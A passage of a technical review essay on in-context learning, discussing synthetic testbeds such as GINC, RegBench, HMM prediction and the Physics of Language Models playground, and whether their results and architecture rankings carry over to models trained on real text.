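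Wang and colleagues trained on up to a million linear weight vectors, far above the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found, but the added variety did not improve performance on quadratic functions or ReLU networks. This is compatible with the earlier finding, although Wang and colleagues present it as a refutation. Varied weights teach a model to handle new weights but give it no examples of nonlinear functions.

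They also trained one transformer on all three kinds of function and tested it on others, such as cubic functions and networks with a different kind of unit. It did about as well as the best of the three single-family models, which was always the one trained on ReLU networks. The mixed model apparently used the family that best fitted the demonstrations, though none was correct. ReLU networks can approximate a wide range of functions, and a model that has learned such a flexible family may handle many new tasks tolerably well.

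To explain the choice, Wang and colleagues extend the mathematics of Lin and Lee's regression testbed. For two groups of training tasks, α and β, the ideal learner's relative weight after seeing the demonstrations is:

weight of α / weight of β = (prior of α / prior of β) × exp(Ψ_inputs + Ψ_fit)

Ψ_inputs is positive if the demonstrations' inputs look more like those of group α, and Ψ_fit should be positive if α's typical function has the lower error on the demonstrations. One condition of the theorem about Ψ_fit is that the matrix xxᵀ has no eigenvalue below 1 for any input x, which is impossible once x has more than one component. The simulations, in which groups with lower error did get more weight, are better evidence.

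### New labels for a familiar rule

Large models can use labels such as "foo" and "bar", but this may not show that they can learn new tasks. Wang and colleagues argue that the models may be combining a familiar rule with retrieval, by finding demonstrations that resemble the test input and copying their label.

They built a regression version of this. The label of an input x is an entry in a fixed list of vectors, at position:

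floor(0.4 · w·x) + s

The weights w and the offset s stay the same throughout a prompt and change between prompts. To answer correctly, a model has to find the demonstrations in the same band of w·x as the test input and copy their shared label. After training with offsets from 100 to 2,000, a transformer could use labels it had never seen, from around position 3,000, but models trained on narrower ranges could not.

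When the researchers replaced w·x with a quadratic function in the test prompts, all the models did badly, and training on a wider range of labels no longer helped. The prompt very likely contained the correct label, but the models couldn't tell which demonstrations to copy it from. Success with arbitrary labels therefore shows that a model can attach new names to categories it can already distinguish, which Pan and colleagues had conceded was possible.

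Wang and colleagues then tested two released models, Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B, on a rule they could not have seen in training. For each prompt, the researchers sorted vocabulary words into ten classes, using random weights on the first 30 of the 4,096 numbers in a word's input vector, and labelled each class with an arbitrary word. Both models stayed close to the 10% accuracy of random guessing. They did much better on a retrieval version, in which the same ten word-label pairs recurred and the model only had to find an earlier copy. The accuracy of Llama-2-7B rose quickly once the pairs started to repeat.

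This contrast doesn't establish that the task's newness caused the failure. To learn the rule, a model must find 30 relevant numbers among 4,096 and estimate ten weights for each. As a control, the researchers trained a GPT-2 model, which learned a similar task well, but its word vectors had only 20 numbers, so its task was much easier. A better control would be to fit a standard statistical classifier to the same demonstrations that the Llama models saw. If it also scored about 10%, the prompts didn't contain enough information.

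Another experiment tested whether Llama-3-8B could combine two familiar operations in a new way. The demonstrations paired each word with its antonym or translation spelled backward, so that "negative" might go with "evitisop". The model was more likely to reverse the input word than to find the antonym and reverse that. Hahn and Goyal's models had similar trouble applying two operations in a single step, and Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuned LLaMA-3 fitted new combinations of functions only after training on a few others. But this kind of failure isn't general, since eight of the 17 models that Yang and colleagues tested preferred the correct combination of made-up endings.

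### Regression from number pairs

Released models do much better on ordinary regression. Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024), in *From Words to Numbers*, gave 12 language models lists of inputs and outputs as text and asked for the next output, without any further training. In one test, each of 50 demonstrations had three input numbers, only one of which affected the output. The table gives the mean absolute error over 100 runs:

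| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 2.26 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.58 |
| Random forest | 5.32 |

The weights ranged from 0 to 100, so a method that ignored the inputs would have had an error of about 40. The inputs in the prompts were rounded to two decimals, which limited how low the error could go. Rounding shifts an input by 0.0025 on average, which changes the output by about 0.125 for an average weight of 50. So linear regression was probably about as accurate as any method could be, and Claude 3 came very close to matching it.

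Claude 3's win over gradient boosting and random forests is less impressive. These general-purpose methods combine many decision trees and don't assume that the function is linear, which puts them at a disadvantage when it is. The result suggests that Claude 3 has at least a bias toward simple linear rules and that the prompt supplied the weights. In the terms of the cipher example, the task used a new parameter from a family that very probably appeared in training.

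Vacareanu and colleagues tried to rule out familiar functions by inventing some of their own, including:

y = x + 10 sin(5πx/100) + 10 cos(6πx/100)

Eight of the ten best methods on this function were language models, and Claude 3 Opus ranked first. It is very unlikely that any of them had seen this exact formula. But the function is smooth and has a single input, so a model could do well by interpolating between neighboring points without finding the formula. The competing methods also ran with their default settings, and tuning might have improved them.

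The language models did poorly on data from randomly initialized neural networks, although they still mostly beat simple baselines such as the average of the earlier outputs. We would expect this if the models depended on familiar kinds of function. But random networks are also harder to learn from a short list of examples, so the experiment can't separate the effects of unfamiliarity and difficulty.

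### Hidden Markov sequences

Tests on hidden Markov models (HMMs) allow a closer comparison with GINC. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025) generated sequences from HMMs with 234 settings and had Qwen and Llama models predict each next token from up to 2,048 earlier ones. They compared the models with the Viterbi algorithm, which used the true transition and emission probabilities to find the most likely sequence of hidden states.

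They counted a model as having converged if its accuracy was within 2.5 percentage points of Viterbi's and at least 95% of it. If Viterbi scored 60%, for instance, the model needed 57.5%. Models converged reliably when two conditions held:

- **Low entropy.** The next state and the emitted token were fairly predictable. With 16 states and transitions close to random, Qwen2.5-7B still had a clear gap after 2,048 tokens. In the most random settings Viterbi itself barely beat guessing, so there was little to learn.
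- **Fast mixing.** The process soon forgot its earlier states. The second-largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix, λ₂, measures this, because the influence of the current state shrinks roughly as λ₂ᵗ after t steps. At λ₂ = 0.5 about 3% remains after five steps, while at λ₂ = 0.99 about 37% remains after a hundred.

The number of hidden states had little effect on convergence speed when relative entropy was held constant. In a representative setting with eight states, Qwen2.5-7B predicted better than the Baum–Welch algorithm, a standard way to estimate a hidden Markov model from data, even though Baum–Welch was given the number of states.

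The best prediction averages over all possible sequences of states, but Viterbi uses only one, so Dai and colleagues are not quite right to treat it as the theoretical optimum. Suppose the current state is A with probability 0.4, and B or C with probability 0.3 each. If A usually emits "x" and the others usually emit "y", Viterbi predicts "x" although "y" is more likely.

The same group corrected this in a follow-up, *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026). It compared 12 models with the exact Bayesian prediction on 75 settings, all with four hidden states in the main experiments. Predictions again generally approached the optimum as the context grew. The Qwen models were the most consistent, while the OLMo-2 models got worse beyond about 1,000 tokens. Qwen3-8B's remaining gap from the optimum had no clear relation to entropy, contrary to the earlier finding.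 The exact baseline may partly explain this difference, though the models and HMMs also differed.

The follow-up also looked for the algorithm behind the predictions. No single candidate matched the models in every setting. The best supported was a "soft n-gram" method, which predicts the next token from a short window of recent ones:

prediction = W_t z_t

Here z_t records which tokens occupied the last few positions, and W_t is a matrix of weights fitted to the sequence so far. To test whether Qwen3-1.7B uses something like this, the researchers ran it on one sequence, changed its activations to match the soft n-gram values for another, and checked whether its prediction changed accordingly. Of the candidate algorithms, the soft n-gram had the strongest effect across the two kinds of HMM they compared most closely. A simpler statistic, how often each token follows the current one, could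 also be read from the activations, but altering it had almost no effect on the prediction when the hidden state changed slowly and the emissions were noisy.

These results are hard to explain by saying the model selects a stored task, because the weights in W_t have to come from the sequence in the prompt. The procedure itself probably comes from pretraining, since learning how recent tokens predict the next one is useful on almost any text.

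Qwen thus handled new transition matrices, on which the GINC transformer failed, but the prompts differed. Qwen was given one uninterrupted sequence, whereas GINC prompts join short pieces in ways that almost never occur in a document. Testing Qwen on GINC prompts for unseen concepts, or the GINC transformer on a long uninterrupted document from a new concept, would show how much this difference matters.

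### How the results fit together

Released models can learn new parameters from a prompt, at least for linear functions and fairly simple HMMs, so a fixed list of tasks describes them poorly. They may still be limited to a fixed list of task families, each with endless parameters, and the transformers that Wang and colleagues trained behaved as if they were. Results on new combinations vary with the model and the operations involved. None of these experiments shows a model learning a task from a family that was certainly absent from its training.

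The last question is difficult because web text contains tables of measurements, statistics exercises, computer logs and puzzles, which include examples of many families that a researcher might think of as new. Wang and colleagues make this point about the regression results, which they don't think contradict their own. A model may have read statistical data from many kinds of function even if it never saw the ones in the test. Vacareanu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule out contamination.

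The reply is reasonable, but like the Bayesian account, it can explain away any success of a released model. Failures aren't decisive either, because a task such as the Llama models' word classification may just have been too hard. More tests on released models with unknown training data won't settle whether in-context learning reaches tasks absent from training.

### An experiment with a fully known corpus

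A researcher who generates the whole corpus can decide exactly what is missing from it. With the ciphers above, one could train a model on a complete corpus that includes all three test tasks, then train others on versions that lack one of them. In each version, an equal amount of other text would replace the missing documents. All the models would get the same prompts. The main accounts predict different patterns of success:

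| What the model does | 12-place shift removed | Shift-and-reverse removed | Whole last family removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selects a stored task | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Fits parameters in known families | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Also recombines known operations | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Learns new kinds of rule | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The model trained on the complete corpus would show whether each task can be learned from the prompt at all, the control that the Llama experiment lacked. Fine-tuning every model on a few hundred examples of the removed task would check that each has the underlying skills with letters. The researcher would also have to confirm that no short combination of the remaining operations reproduces the last cipher, because otherwise removing it would only test recombination.

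Experiments should also vary the number of families. Wang and colleagues trained on at most three, while models succeeded on new parameters only after training on thousands of examples from one family. A model trained on ten families may only be able to choose among them, while one trained on thousands may learn how to find a rule of a new kind. Repeating the experiment with 10, 100 and 1,000 families would test this.

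## Whether model size and architecture matter in the same way

If a testbed is realistic, the models that do best in it should also do best when trained on real text. This requirement is demanding because a testbed is less likely to rank many models correctly by luck than to match the behavior of one. It is also fairly easy to check, since researchers have trained several of the same architectures on both artificial data and real text.

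### Larger transformers in GINC

Xie and colleagues trained transformers of three sizes and an LSTM on GINC, their corpus from five hidden Markov models. The table gives accuracy (in percent) with 64 demonstrations of ten tokens, averaged over five training runs, with 95% intervals:

| Model | Parameters | Vocabulary 50 | Vocabulary 100 | Vocabulary 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29 million | 60.2 ± 5.7 | 67.4 ± 4.7 | 92.8 ± 1.9 |
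| Transformer, 12 layers | 85 million | 81.2 ± 7.1 | 84.6 ± 3.0 | 98.4 ± 0.4 |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 115 million | 84.7 ± 3.4 | 88.7 ± 1.6 | 98.1 ± 0.5 |
| LSTM | 28 million | 95.8 ± 1.1 | 95.8 ± 1.5 | 99.2 ± 1.1 |

Accuracy mostly rises with transformer size, as it did in the GPT-3 family. Part of the jump from 4 to 12 layers probably comes from a better fit to the corpus, since the four-layer model also had a higher loss. But with the vocabulary of 50, the 12-layer and 16-layer models both had a validation loss of 1.33, and the larger one was 3.5 points more accurate. Xie and colleagues suggest that size can improve in-context learning even when it doesn't improve the loss.

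The evidence for this is weak. The two intervals overlap, and a difference of 3.5 points is well within the noise. The gain of 4.1 points with the vocabulary of 100 is somewhat clearer. It disappears with 150, although both models are so close to a perfect score that a gain would be hard to see. These figures also cover only prompts with 64 demonstrations, whereas the claim about GPT-3 was a different one, that few-shot accuracy rose faster with size than zero-shot accuracy.

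### The LSTM's lead

The LSTM had the fewest parameters and the highest accuracy with every vocabulary. It was apparently better at handling prompts, since it didn't fit ordinary documents better than the larger transformers did. With the vocabulary of 50, its validation loss was 1.35, slightly worse than theirs.

Xie and colleagues suggest that LSTMs do well because they resemble hidden Markov models. An LSTM updates a fixed-size memory after each token. Similarly, the ideal predictor for a known hidden Markov model only has to update its estimate of the current state after each token. Attention to distant tokens adds little when that estimate already contains everything relevant about the past.

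Transformers have long since replaced LSTMs in large language models, partly because LSTMs process tokens one after another, which makes training slow on modern hardware. Nobody seems to have trained an LSTM at the scale of GPT-3, so we can't be sure that it would be worse at few-shot prompts. This ranking therefore may not be a failure of the testbed, but it does show that an architecture can do better on a corpus because of how the corpus was made.

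### RegBench

A different corpus with hidden states gives the opposite ranking. Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, introduced RegBench, a test in which a model sees strings from an unfamiliar artificial language and has to continue them. A finite automaton, a set of states connected by labeled arrows, defines each language. The researchers generated the data as follows:

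1. Draw between 4 and 12 states, and between 4 and 18 symbols from a shared set of 18.
2. Give each state one to four outgoing arrows, each with a different symbol and leading to another state.
3. Generate a string of up to 50 symbols by following arrows at random, with every arrow out of a state equally likely.
4. Join 10 to 20 strings from the same automaton into one sequence.

Suppose "a" leads from state 1 to state 2, "c" leads from state 1 to state 3, and the only arrow out of state 2 is "b". Then "b" always follows an "a" that leaves state 1, and a model can learn this from the earlier strings. Every test sequence comes from an automaton that never appeared in training.

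These automata are equivalent to a kind of hidden Markov model, so RegBench is closely related to GINC. However, it uses a new process for every sequence instead of five fixed ones. Its training and test sequences also have the same layout, so the models are trained directly for in-context learning.

Akyürek and colleagues compared ten architectures, with training sets of 150 to 40,000 sequences. Transformers did much better than all the others, including the LSTM. Most of the others did worse than simple statistical methods unless they had a very large training set. No architecture did well with a single layer. Additional layers steadily improved the transformers but made the other models overfit. Most of these differences would not have shown up on a simpler test, associative recall, which every neural model except one solved after 5,000 training examples.

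GINC and RegBench probably favor different architectures because a model finds the rule in different places. In GINC, it can store all five transition tables in its weights and only has to track the current state, which suits an LSTM. In RegBench, it has to look up what followed similar symbols earlier in the sequence, which suits attention. The family of hidden Markov models built by Elmoznino and colleagues has shared parts that a model could also store, and it too favored models without standard attention. The choice between a few fixed processes and many new ones may therefore also determine which architecture does best.

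### N-gram heads, from automata to natural text

To find out how the transformers solved RegBench, Akyürek and colleagues examined one with eight layers and a single head in each. Two early heads attended to the previous token. A later head found earlier occurrences of the last two symbols and attended to the symbol that followed them. They call this an n-gram head, which is an induction head that matches two symbols instead of one.

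The models' predictions fit this description. The researchers compared predictions by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common:

distance = ½ Σ | p(symbol) − q(symbol) |

Over the first 100 symbols, a 12-layer transformer's predictions were at a distance of 0.21 from those of a method that counts what followed the last two symbols, and 0.31 from those of a method designed to reconstruct the automaton. They were closest, at 0.16, to those of a small network trained to combine such counts. Dai and colleagues later found that a similar method, the soft n-gram, best explained how Qwen3-1.7B predicts hidden Markov sequences, so this part of the testbed has some support from a released model.

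Akyürek and colleagues then built the mechanism into other architectures. The new layer has a fixed attention pattern and two trained matrices:

new vector = W₁ · (current vector) + W₂ · (average vector at the positions that followed earlier copies of the last n tokens)

They added layers with n = 1, 2 and 3 to two models, RetNet and GLA (gated linear attention), which compress earlier text into a fixed-size memory instead of attending to each token. They also trained language models with 340 million parameters, with and without these layers, on 7 billion tokens of SlimPajama. The table shows accuracy on RegBench after training on 2,500 sequences, measured as the share of predictions that the automaton allows. Lower perplexity is better.

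| Model | RegBench, plain | RegBench, with n-gram layers | Text perplexity, plain | Text perplexity, with n-gram layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 92.6% | – | 16.96 | 15.82 |
| RetNet | 80.0% | 94.0% | 16.55 | 15.86 |
| GLA | 52.6% | 94.6% | 15.65 | 15.24 |

The added layers improved every model, including the transformer, which improved the most on text (6.7%). Longer matches helped in both settings. In GLA, layers that match only one token lowered perplexity by 0.11, while the full set lowered it by 0.41. This is a success for the testbed, because a mechanism discovered on random automata also improved models of English.

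The ranking of the plain models, however, was exactly reversed, with GLA worst on RegBench and best on text. The two experiments used slightly different types of transformer, but that is unlikely to explain a reversal this large. A more likely reason is that perplexity averages over all tokens, and most tokens depend more on grammar and common phrases than on patterns in the context. The paper doesn't test the text-trained models on few-shot prompts, so we don't know whether their ranking there would have matched the one on RegBench.

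### Models that reuse their layers

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* is one of the few papers to compare models on both RegBench and few-shot prompts. It tests two alternatives to an ordinary transformer. A grown model starts training with a few layers and repeatedly copies some of them, and the copies then train separately. A looped model passes its vectors through the same layers more than once.

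On RegBench, the looped and grown models predicted strings from new automata better than an ordinary transformer of the same depth. The researchers then trained all three designs at the 3-billion-parameter scale on the same 100 billion tokens of real text. The looped and grown models again gained more from context, and they did better on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, at every number of demonstrations tested. The grown model's lead widened with more demonstrations and reached about 7 points with eight, by which point the looped model's lead had almost disappeared.

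The widening lead is the strongest evidence, since a constant lead could mean only that the grown model is better at mathematics. By that standard, the RegBench results correctly predicted the grown model's advantage but did not clearly predict the looped model's. The looped model on RegBench also had vectors twice as wide as the others, which may have helped it. With only three designs, the two rankings could easily agree by coincidence.

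The looped model had a higher loss on text than the ordinary transformer, even at the end of long passages, but a better few-shot score. GINC's LSTM also had a slightly worse loss but higher accuracy. Loss is therefore a poor substitute for few-shot tests for comparing architectures.

In the same paper, a smaller model learned to use context earlier in training than a larger one, an effect unlike any reported for GPT-3. The models were ordinary transformers with 4 and 12 layers, trained on an image-labeling task where the labels changed in every sequence, so that a model could learn them only from context. Both eventually reached almost 100% accuracy. Small models may look better in a testbed that is easy enough for them to master, especially if the experiment stops early.

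### A synthetic playground and Canon layers

The largest test of whether rankings transfer comes from *Physics of Language Models*, a series by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu. Part 4.1 trains models with fewer than 100 million parameters from scratch on five artificial tasks, which together form what it calls a playground:

- **Depo** tests depth of reasoning. The prompt lists links such as A → C, C → B and B → A, and the model has to name the item several links after a given one without writing the steps in between.
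- **Brevo** tests breadth. The model lists everything that an item depends on, directly or indirectly.
- **Capo** measures how many facts from invented biographies a model can store per parameter.
- **Mano** requires arithmetic with memorized tables, again without intermediate steps.
- **Lano** requires valid sentences from an artificial grammar.

Experiments in this playground led to Canon layers, which give each token direct access to its neighbors. At position t, a Canon layer computes:

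h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀⊙hₜ + w₁⊙hₜ₋₁ + w₂⊙hₜ₋₂ + w₃⊙hₜ₋₃

Here hₜ is the token's vector, the w's are trained weights, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A Canon layer makes induction easier. An induction head normally relies on an earlier attention layer to record which token came before each position. A Canon layer records this directly by adding a weighted copy of the previous token's vector, so the model can do without the extra attention layer. In a test of copying 500 tokens, a one-layer transformer needed vectors of at least 128 numbers, while 16 were enough with a Canon layer.

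The full design adds Canon layers at up to four points in each block, which increases the parameter count of small models by less than 0.5%. On one version of Depo, an ordinary transformer scored almost zero on questions with four links, while one with Canon layers scored over 50% on questions with eight. Saving one attention layer can't explain such a large gain, and adding Canon layers to the first block alone produced only a small part of it. Allen-Zhu attributes the rest to faster learning, since a model learns to answer questions with one link before those with two, and so on. With unlimited training, an ordinary transformer might reach similar accuracy.

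The playground also compared transformers with three linear models: GLA, Gated DeltaNet (GDN) and Mamba2. When all four had Canon layers, the linear models stored about 40% more facts per parameter, but transformers could follow two to four times as many links. This fits the difference between GINC and RegBench, where fixed-memory models did well when they could store the rules and badly when they had to look them up.

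### Which rankings held on real text

Part 4.1 tried to confirm these results with 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens of web text, but the experiment was too noisy. Changing only the random seed could move a benchmark score by 4 points or more, and most differences between well-tuned architectures were smaller than that.

Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, dated December 2025, repeats the comparison at a much larger scale, with 64 training runs. The models have 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, and each run uses 1 to 2 trillion tokens. The table gives average accuracy on 13 standard benchmarks of knowledge and common sense after 1 trillion tokens, without and with Canon layers. GLA5 and GDN2 are improved versions of GLA and GDN.

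| Architecture | 1.3 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 57.7 → 58.9 | 62.3 → 63.8 | 66.9 → 67.7 |
| GLA5 | 56.9 → 59.7 | 63.0 → 64.2 | 67.6 → 68.0 |
| GDN2 | 58.0 → 59.4 | 63.7 → 64.2 | 68.0 → 68.2 |
| Mamba2 | 58.1 → 58.1 | 62.4 → 63.6 | 67.3 → 67.2 |

Canon layers improved transformers in every matched pair of runs, as results from the playground had predicted. At 8 billion parameters, the transformer with Canon layers needed about 30% fewer tokens to match the ordinary one on the MMLU exam questions. The playground results had also predicted that, with Canon layers, the simple GLA would catch up with the more elaborate GDN and overtake Mamba2. This held at all three sizes. Differences of a few tenths of a point would be weak evidence by themselves, but the training-loss curves of GLA5 and GDN2 also became nearly identical.

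The prediction that Canon layers help GLA5 most, GDN2 less and Mamba2 least is less secure. Part 4.2 reports this order at every size. The training losses support it, but at 3 billion parameters the benchmark averages don't, because Mamba2 gained as much as GLA5 and more than twice as much as GDN2. The benefit to the linear models also shrinks with size. For GLA5, the saving in tokens fell from 62% to 40% to 24% as the models grew, so the effect might be small in a much larger model. The transformer's saving stayed between 25% and 32%.

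The prediction about reasoning depth remains untested. Part 4.2 gives each model the birth years of three people, names another person born in the same year as each, and asks for the birth year of one of these other three people. This needs only two links, but almost every model stayed near the 33.3% expected from guessing, though the 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%. Playground models with less than a hundredth as many parameters followed eight or more links, because their training consisted of such questions. The playground is therefore a poor guide to how large a model must be to learn a skill from web text, even where it ranks architectures correctly.

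### Retrieval from a short context

The playground's clearest success was showing that linear models make errors when they retrieve information from the prompt, a weakness that the benchmark averages hide. On those averages, almost every linear model matched or beat the ordinary transformer, and with Canon layers, GLA5 and GDN2 beat even the improved transformer.

To test this, Allen-Zhu gave each model five sentences that state people's birth years, mixed with unrelated text from Wikipedia, and asked for one of the years. Without the unrelated text, every model scored at least 99%. The 1.3-billion-parameter linear models already had trouble with 500 tokens of it. At 8 billion parameters, the results were:

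| Unrelated text | Transformers | Linear models |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | at least 99.5% | 94.9% to 98.2% |
| 2,000 tokens | above 97% | 68.2% at best |

With 500 tokens, the weakness is large in small models and modest in larger ones. It becomes severe again with 2,000 tokens, which is still well within the length of text the models were trained on.

The errors must come from how the models store the information or read it back, since their fixed-size memories have far more room than five names and years require. A common test that hides an odd sentence about a "magic number" in a long text doesn't reveal these errors. Every model scored above 99% on it at 500 tokens, probably because such a sentence stands out.

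### What a correct ranking proves

These results strongly support using small artificial tasks to choose architectures. A playground run takes 10 to 128 GPU-hours, while an 8-billion-parameter run takes about 40,000 and costs roughly $100,000. The results are much weaker support for using the playground as a model of in-context learning, because it can predict which architecture will perform best without reproducing few-shot behavior.

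Canon layers help wherever a model needs information from neighboring tokens, which is almost everywhere in text, so the playground could predict their benefit even if few-shot prompting worked completely differently in real models. The playground's models are also trained on each test task throughout, so their abilities don't emerge from predicting ordinary text. The real-text benchmarks also provide little evidence about few-shot prompting, since they mostly measure stored knowledge.

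Retrieval is more relevant, because a model can't use a demonstration it can't find. But the retrieval prompts contain no worked examples, and good retrieval may matter less for few-shot prompts than one would expect. Şahin and colleagues trained a model in a way that discouraged copying, and it almost matched an ordinary model on few-shot tasks. A linear model with poor recall might also do well when many demonstrations all illustrate the same task.

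A testbed can reproduce the in-context learning behavior of large language models and still rank architectures incorrectly. GINC reproduces several of GPT-3's few-shot patterns, including sensitivity to example order, but an LSTM outperforms Transformers on it. This doesn't prove that GINC's account of in-context learning is wrong, because the five fixed processes that generate its data may favor LSTMs for unrelated reasons.

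A fairer test would rank architectures by how much they gain from correct demonstrations over shuffled ones, both in the testbed and after training on text. Part of this is already possible because the 16 transformers from Part 4.2 are public and form eight matched pairs with and without Canon layers. Researchers could give each pair the same few-shot prompts with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". If Canon layers made no difference on these prompts, the playground would still be useful for designing models, but its success would not be a reason to use it as a stand-in for few-shot learning.
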